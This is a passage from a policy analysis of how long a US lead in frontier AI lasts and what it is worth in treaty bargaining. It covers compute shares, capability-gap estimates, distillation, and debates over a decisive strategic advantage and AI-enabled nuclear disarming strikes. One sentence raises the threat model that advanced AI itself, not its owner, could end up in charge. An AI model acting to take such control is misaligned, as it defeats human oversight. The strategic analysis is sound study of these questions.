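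This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union had to build an entire plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, and Britain was short of money and skilled staff, so missing skills explain only part of the delay. Other countries' first tests also all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted as evidence against a strong form of their argument. They qualified their argument further because later designers would know from past programmes how hard the task was, could learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

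Within these limits, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skills could die out if all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations. A state that wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent much of it. Ritchie (2023) extended the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that to make disarmament hard to reverse, a state has to dismantle a whole system of materials, skills and institutions as well as the weapons.

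The argument hardly applies to model weights. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as anything people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy, for example in "computer files". A model's weights are a computer file. Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of a bomb, but their engineers still had to build one. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product, and would need only enough chips and some competent engineers to run it. A single hidden copy would preserve the capability indefinitely.

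Code is also explicit but less complete. The programs that train a large model depend on a particular arrangement of chips and data, and a newcomer may not know which settings matter or why an earlier attempt failed. Stolen code would therefore save a rival some of the work, much as Fuchs's diagram did.

Trained staff are the closest match to the bomb designers. They learn from experience which experiments are worth running and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. A country that disbanded its AI labs would eventually lose some of this knowledge, but the loss would take decades if nuclear weapons are a guide, and negotiators are more likely to discuss pauses of a few years. Far more people have the relevant skills than ever designed bombs, and they work for many companies in several countries. A stored model that can write training code could also help a new team relearn some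 of what the old one knew.

A government can agree to stop using a model or to stop training new ones, but it cannot credibly offer to forget how to build them. If it breaks the agreement, it will restart from close to where it left off. A rival has to take this into account, and may ask for something the leader can give up. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could check its records against the uranium it still had, and the nearest equivalent of uranium for AI is chips.

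### Compute as a physical stock

Belfield emphasises that frontier AI needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure. The chips sit in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, and very few companies can make the chips. Each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

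Compute is also scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply. As with land, what one country holds therefore partly limits what others can hold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies (CNAS, 2026).

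In the latest independent estimate of national shares, dated 27 October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and found that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was between 60 and 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reproduced in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

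Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire had already published the same percentages in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. They assume that Huawei makes twice as many chips as in his middle case, which puts its output at under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

An independent estimate supports the figure for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips that year, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. That makes Huawei's share just under 4 per cent, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. But these figures cover only the two companies' output and understate the computing power available to China, because Chinese labs also use chips they import, smuggle or rent.

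A treaty that limited compute would have to define what counts, and the definition would change the ratio between countries, as it did with half-built battleships in 1921. China has received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weak. Its share would be smaller still if negotiators counted ownership. Excluding smuggled chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025.

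Chinese labs also rent chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such chips supply about a fifth of China's compute, and about a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Unlike an army, which has to be on the land it controls, a lab in Shanghai can train a model on chips in another country. Renting leaves the lab vulnerable to American rules. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute.

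Computing power is easier to measure than models are, but the figures are still imprecise. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds, because outsiders have limited information about China's data centres. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times its lowest. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a large site. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

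Installed compute is the easiest part of an AI lead to turn into treaty terms. A data centre built before the talks resembles China's artificial islands. Rivals can see it, its owner will not want to dismantle it, and negotiators can use it as a baseline. A compute cap could write the American advantage into a treaty, as tonnage limits did with naval strength.

### Why chips lose value

A state that holds a tenth of a disputed territory will still hold a tenth in two years if the border doesn't move. Its share of the world's AI chips would shrink if it stopped buying them, because the total keeps growing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that had 10 per cent of the capacity and bought nothing more would have about 3 per cent after one year and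 less than 1 per cent after two.

Growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity also grew at that rate, the same country's share would still fall to 4 per cent in a year. Even the leader, the United States, has to add more than twice its existing stock every year to keep its share of a total that grows 3.3-fold annually.

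Newer chips are also much better. Epoch estimates that one Nvidia GB300 can do as much as eight older H200s when running AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. In a trial with one model, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed, so its actual advantage may be different. Moving next to Nvidia's VR200 should bring a smaller gain of about 2.2 times.

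McGuire estimates that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has also grown, about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a run two years from now would need almost 18 times as much as one today, and a data centre that can train a leading model this year would soon be too small.

An old chip still performs as many calculations as it did when new, and its owner can usually find customers for it. Better software may even make it more useful. But the chip loses its value as part of a lead, since rivals benefit from better software too. Uranium and plutonium are more like land, because a state can still make a bomb from plutonium it produced in the 1960s.

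A data centre's site and grid connection are the parts of AI most like land, because they keep their value better than the chips. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so an owner could multiply its computing capacity by replacing the chips and keeping the same building and power supply.

The American advantage in compute therefore depends less on the chips already installed than on continued access to new ones. If a treaty stopped every country from installing new chips, the installed ones would matter more, because they would keep their share of the world's compute until they wore out.

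## How long does a lead in frontier AI last?

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and on broad measures American models have led since at least 2023. In late 2026, several analysts put the best Chinese models six to seven months behind. Other figures from that year range from almost no gap to nine months. Analysts tested different skills at different times, and some gave the gap as a percentage rather than in months.

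### Three measurements of the gap

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, its researchers took the best Chinese model then available and worked out how long ago the best American model had scored about the same. In data up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, then 14 months old.

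The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The tests covered cyber attacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

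Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. It relied on a leaderboard where people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. The best American model's rating was 2.7 per cent higher than the best Chinese model's. That percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the leader's rating were 1,500, the difference would be about 40 points, and on the usual chess-style scale voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, so they do not show how long the follower would need to catch up.

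### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the lead depend most on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's results show how much the gap can vary between tests. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but only 44 per cent on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.

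Good models all score near the top of an easy test, so it can't distinguish between them. Developers can also train a model towards tests they have seen. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index, added more private tests in September to prevent this. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate of eight months is better evidence than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

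Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Inc. Russia reported that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the smallest gap on record. On LiveBench, one of the rankings behind the story, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. If progress near the top of a test is slow, two points could represent months of work.

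The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops suddenly. A gap measured just after a Chinese release is therefore smaller than average.

Several estimates from the second half of 2026 show how much the measured lead depends on the model and the skill tested. One is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and another is a calculation by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported one by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at cyber skills. Some of these estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights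 anyone can download, with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with US ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons usually give similar results.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Model | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | About 4 |
| July | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Distance from closed models | 4 to 7 |
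| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| Autumn | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

The gap between open-weight and closed models was probably narrowest from January through the summer of 2026. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of only four months since January. The British institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

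A gap of a few months can still separate a model that can do a task from one that can't. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known software flaws. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The gap seems to have widened again in the autumn. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. By 27 November, the best Chinese model scored 47, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so the new American models explain only part of the difference. The Tom's Hardware article forecast that the gap could grow to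 nine months. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still put it at six to seven months.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All these figures in months measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A government deciding whether to wait for better terms needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two periods are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed.

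Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on some scale of ability. If the leader gains 20 points a year, it passed the follower's current level six months ago (10 ÷ 20 of a year), which is the backward-looking gap. If the follower gains 15 points a year, it will take eight months (10 ÷ 15 of a year) to reach the leader's current level.

In July, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about as good as American models from four to five months earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations on 7 April, was much stronger. If past trends continue, a Chinese model would match it 8.6 to 11 months after that date. This projection relies on a score for Mythos Preview converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still put a Chinese equal to Mythos Preview months away.

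Published figures also understate the American lead because they are based on release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the real gap eight to nine months. The two-month adjustment is one writer's estimate, and outsiders cannot check what either country's labs hold back.

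### How a rival catches up

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the best-documented way for a rival to catch up. American labs now use much of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and the lab's software rewards the attempts that succeed. A rival that distills an American model can skip much of this trial and error.

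Developers also do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is about companies that do it against the model owner's terms. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

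A weaker model can improve a lot by imitating a stronger one. The same article describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek's strongest model. Matching a frontier model this way would take far more data.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the leading American labs' lead by about 6.5 months, ChinaTalk reports. It started from those labs' roughly 16-fold advantage in compute, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the 6.5 months leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observed. The match is encouraging, but the estimate for distillation rests on very little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments, and other ways of catching up could explain some of the 6.5 months.

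American companies are trying to stop Chinese labs from training on their models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced data harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and a coding model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can run the code the model writes, keep what works and train on that.

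A lab that only copies will find it hard to get ahead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported his view that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. The value of distilling any one model also fades. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes this point about Claude, whose skill at long tasks was worth copying because no other model quite matched it.

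Published research also helps followers, but they need time to use it. In Epoch AI's analysis, a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. Epoch doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Espionage could help a rival catch up much faster, though stealing one model's weights would not give it that model's successor. ChinaTalk lists theft among the ways Chinese labs might benefit from American work but does not estimate how many months it has saved them.

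Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Yang Zhilin, who runs Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, returned to China from the United States. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Pay at Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level, and researchers there have fewer chips for experiments.

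The cost of using a model, which is separate from the cost of developing it, is also falling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 with today's best model would cost about $22 in seven months. This helps a follower with few chips make wide use of older capabilities, but the leader's costs fall too.

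### What could make the lead longer

Chip controls slow the follower directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, amid new US curbs on chip rental. If the chip controls and the measures against distillation both hold, Chinese labs will progress more slowly than their record suggests, and the forward-looking gap will grow before the backward-looking gap reflects the change.

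AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect, but the speed-up is hard to measure. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. A later METR experiment pointed to a speed-up, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the effect hard to measure. The tools have improved so much since the first trial that its figure is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust labs' own impressions of their speed.

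Public results do not clearly show the leader pulling away. In July, scaling01 found that Anthropic's best scores were rising by 25 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate was 18. By contrast, Mozilla found that the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Followers can also use AI in their own research. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run quickly on AI chips.

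However, a lead can compound even while the gap in months stays stable. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, and AI then makes its progress 50 per cent faster but its rival's only 20 per cent faster. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 18 months, and the rival as much as it used to make in 14.4. The lead grows from 7 to 10.6 months of work at the old speed. But the leader now does that much work in 7.1 months, so the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the rival is now) hardly changes. The rival would need 8.8 months to reach the leader's current position.

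### Months of lead and years of talks

Most major arms treaties have taken far longer to negotiate than a rival now needs to match a leading model.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Months to signature | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | 3 | August 1923 |
| New START (US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 | February 2011 |
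| SALT I Interim Agreement | November 1969 | May 1972 | 30 | October 1972 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | 32 | Not in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first American draft) | July 1968 | 35 | March 1970 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 72 | June 1988 |
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | June 1982 | July 1991 | 109 | December 1994 |

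The table lists only talks that succeeded and leaves out those that went on for years and produced nothing. The two quickest negotiations also had unusual advantages. In 1921 Hughes arrived with a complete plan, and the delegates could count the ships. The New START negotiators could borrow definitions and inspection methods from START I. Governments negotiating over AI would have no agreed unit of measurement and no earlier treaty to copy. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in May 2024. By December 2026, about as much time had passed as SALT I took, but they had not begun negotiating limits on development.

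If talks on AI lasted 32 months, the middle figure in the table, and the rival took 8 to 11 months to match the model the leader had at the start, about two years of talks would remain at that point.

The United States could still be ahead when a later agreement is signed, since its labs have kept it ahead for more than three years by releasing better models. A single company's lead is less secure. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that topped its index after GPT-4, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

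The value of a lead in treaty bargaining depends on how long both sides expect the lead to last. In the earlier bargaining example, an advantage that lasted as long as the treaty gave the leader 60 of the 100 points of benefit each year, and its rival 40. If both sides expected the rival to catch up in seven months and the treaty's benefits to last ten years, the same method would give the leader 50.6. A leader that wants more has to convince its rival that the leader will keep producing better models for years, or find an agreement the two sides can conclude in months.

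A leader that slows AI development uses up its lead. In Qian's account, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would use up less of the lead than this suggests. If American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait about six months for new models to learn from.

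## Could a lead grow so large that the leader needs no agreement?

A seven-month lead adds almost nothing to the leader's share of a ten-year treaty if both sides expect the lead to fade. Some researchers think a lead in AI could instead grow until the leader can get what it wants from every rival and keep that position indefinitely. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

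Such a leader would gain little from a treaty. In the earlier bargaining example, two states could share benefits worth 100. If one could take 95 without a deal and leave its rival with nothing, the deal would add only 5. Under Nash's rule, the two would split that 5 equally, so the leader would end up with 97.5 and would lose only 2.5 if the rival refused to sign.

### The argument in five steps

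Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for this outcome in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, traced the same reasoning through statements by him and others:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. A lead of months becomes a very large gap in ability.
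3. The leader's AI develops new weapons or overwhelming cyber power.
4. The leader can then neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
5. It stops their AI programmes and keeps its position.

The argument also assumes that the leader can control its own AI. Many people who expect equally rapid progress doubt this, and think the AI itself would end up in charge.

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one, which goes further than his company's 2026 policy paper. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let it defeat their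 nuclear forces too. Only a strategic monopoly would let the leader ignore what a nuclear-armed rival will accept.

### From faster research to a wider gap

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The paper estimates that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, so research would accelerate sharply once AI's contribution rivalled people's.

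If AI progress became ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old rate. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares the effect to cyclists riding thirty seconds apart, where the distance between them grows as they speed up downhill.

Six years of ordinary progress is a large advantage but probably not a decisive one. If Russia had stopped modernising its nuclear forces in 2020, it would still have been able to retaliate in 2026. At a hundred times the old speed, the same seven-month lead would be worth 58 years of progress. The argument therefore depends on an extreme acceleration, a longer lead, or an unusually useful discovery within those six years of progress.

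Weapons may also advance more slowly than AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation. They expect less where experiments are slow or expensive, as many weapons tests are.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's models, but not over one whose models are only slightly worse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people.) IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise holds that reaching some threshold a week early would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap.

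Aschenbrenner argues that if progress accelerates enough, AI could go from roughly human-level to far better than people within months. The disagreement is about speed, and public results do not yet clearly show the lead growing.

### From better AI to better weapons

Those who think a lead could grow that large expect superhuman hacking, vast drone swarms, much better missile defences and new weapons of mass destruction. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND include the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" in their 2025 list of five hard security problems that AGI poses. James Fearon, who modelled bargaining and territory in the 1990s, thinks their sudden appearance is too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

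An AI could design an excellent drone in a day, but an army would still need factories to build it and soldiers trained to use it. Fearon expects this work to slow any advantage, because it requires thousands of decisions by people with different interests. Early adopters can still gain a lot. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI could help a state take land from a non-nuclear opponent, or land that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital.

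In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that intelligence alone can win a war between well-armed states. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but its army could have been surrounded if the Allies had reacted sooner. Weisiger argues that an AI might find the best gamble available, but it would still be a gamble. Successful weapons also attract countermeasures, such as the jammers and nets that both sides in Ukraine use against drones.

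Weisiger considers cyber attack the area where AI is most likely to far outperform people. He notes that even there, an AI has no reliable way to reach a system that is physically separate from other networks.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, two of whom work at Los Alamos, wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They found little comfort in this, since any country that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

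### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A state deters attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not made North Korea give up its weapons. An AI that greatly enlarged the American economy or improved American drones would not change this, as long as some North Korean missiles were likely to survive a first strike.

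*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in detail that AI could remove this protection. Pimpale accepts that disarming a nuclear-armed rival is very hard today. An attacker would have to stop its rival from launching while the attacking missiles were still in the air. It would have to destroy every silo, mobile launcher and submarine at nearly the same time and shoot down any missile that survived. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use nuclear weapons first.

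Suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33 per cent chance of destroying all 110. To reach 90 per cent overall, it would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each target. In practice the chances are not independent, because one new sensor might expose every submarine and one software fault might spoil the whole attack.

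#### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and former White House official Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs*, gave the reasons in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

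AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find submarines. Pimpale imagines a large fleet of radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, and other satellites that use lasers to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The defender could respond with decoys that play recorded submarine noise, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that they could even operate in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

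#### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to finding them, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine. In most public studies, the attacker then bombards the area around each truck with nuclear warheads, so it needs fewer warheads if it knows the truck's location more precisely. But the defender can hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks or drive faster. Winter-Levy emphasises that these countermeasures do not require AI as advanced as the attacker's.

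#### Command systems

An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible threat here and the hardest to assess. The attacker would need to stay undetected inside the network, and it could not test its software on the real target without seeming to start an attack.

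Silencing the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Fearon suggests protecting orders with printed tables of random codes as well as encryption. If each code is truly random, secret and used only once, no computer can break it.

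#### Missile defence

Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and fly between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes. They can release decoys that cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy cites an American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a state could try to smuggle a bomb into a harbour.

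### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale replies that most of these obstacles are expensive rather than physically impossible to overcome. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses a spending contest. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would win.

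He himself expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, while the illustration requires a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Cheap decoys would make the required cut even larger.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale examined two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the cut would have to come from production and purchased parts. He gives reasons to think it could. For example, a navigation device for satellites can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

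### The speed of attack and defence

Objections that rely on countermeasures assume that the defender has time to take them. In the United States, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. They doubt that a force that changes this slowly could keep up with rapidly improving AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress used to be slow enough for rivals to protect their forces in time, but that AI-driven weapons research may move too fast for that.

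This is the strongest reply to the sceptics, but it applies to both sides. An attacker would also need years to build thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rivals would see them. Nets and decoys take much less time to build. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing a wide variety of ways to retaliate, including designs the United States has developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They warn that these preparations could start an arms race.

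The most dangerous case is a sudden improvement that rivals cannot see. Winter-Levy points out that better AI could find launchers in data that a country already collects, without new satellites. The US Navy offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it at times tracked Soviet submarines better than people commonly assume, though never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think their conclusions about deterrence could change if AI progress were extremely fast.

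### How sure would a leader have to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike. If we leave out the cost of making the attack, a state is indifferent between striking and waiting when the prize is worth

V∗ = (1 − π)D / π

where π is the chance that the strike works and D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of success would strike only if the prize were worth at least a ninth of that damage. If failure would cost nine cities, winning would have to be worth the loss of one. At 50 per cent, the prize would have to be worth all nine.

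Nobody could rehearse the full attack, so the leader would not know which figure was right. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

The same paper argues that a race to AGI differs from a nuclear standoff because the loser would have no second strike. But its model assumes the winner's AGI would bring absolute domination. If submarines and mobile launchers would still survive a first strike, the loser could retaliate and the usual nuclear deterrence would apply. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that superintelligent AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine nuclear retaliation.

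Even an imperfect ability to disarm a rival could affect negotiations. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons changes little, since the remaining 10 per cent would be devastating. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the rival believes the leader could limit the damage from retaliation, the leader's threats become more credible. This would give the leader a bargaining advantage, perhaps a large one, but the rival's consent would still matter.

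### Keeping the position

A state that could disarm its rivals would still have to decide to do so, and then prevent them from recovering. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb programme. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to public opinion and to a reluctance to start another war. Weisiger adds that military superiority did not let the United States impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. But stopping a country's AI programme is a narrower aim than governing the country, and the leader's own AI might make surveillance much easier.

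Aschenbrenner himself expected an agreement at this stage. Once it became clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for China accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI. The leader would largely dictate the terms, but it would still offer something because a rival that cooperates is easier to control than one that resists.

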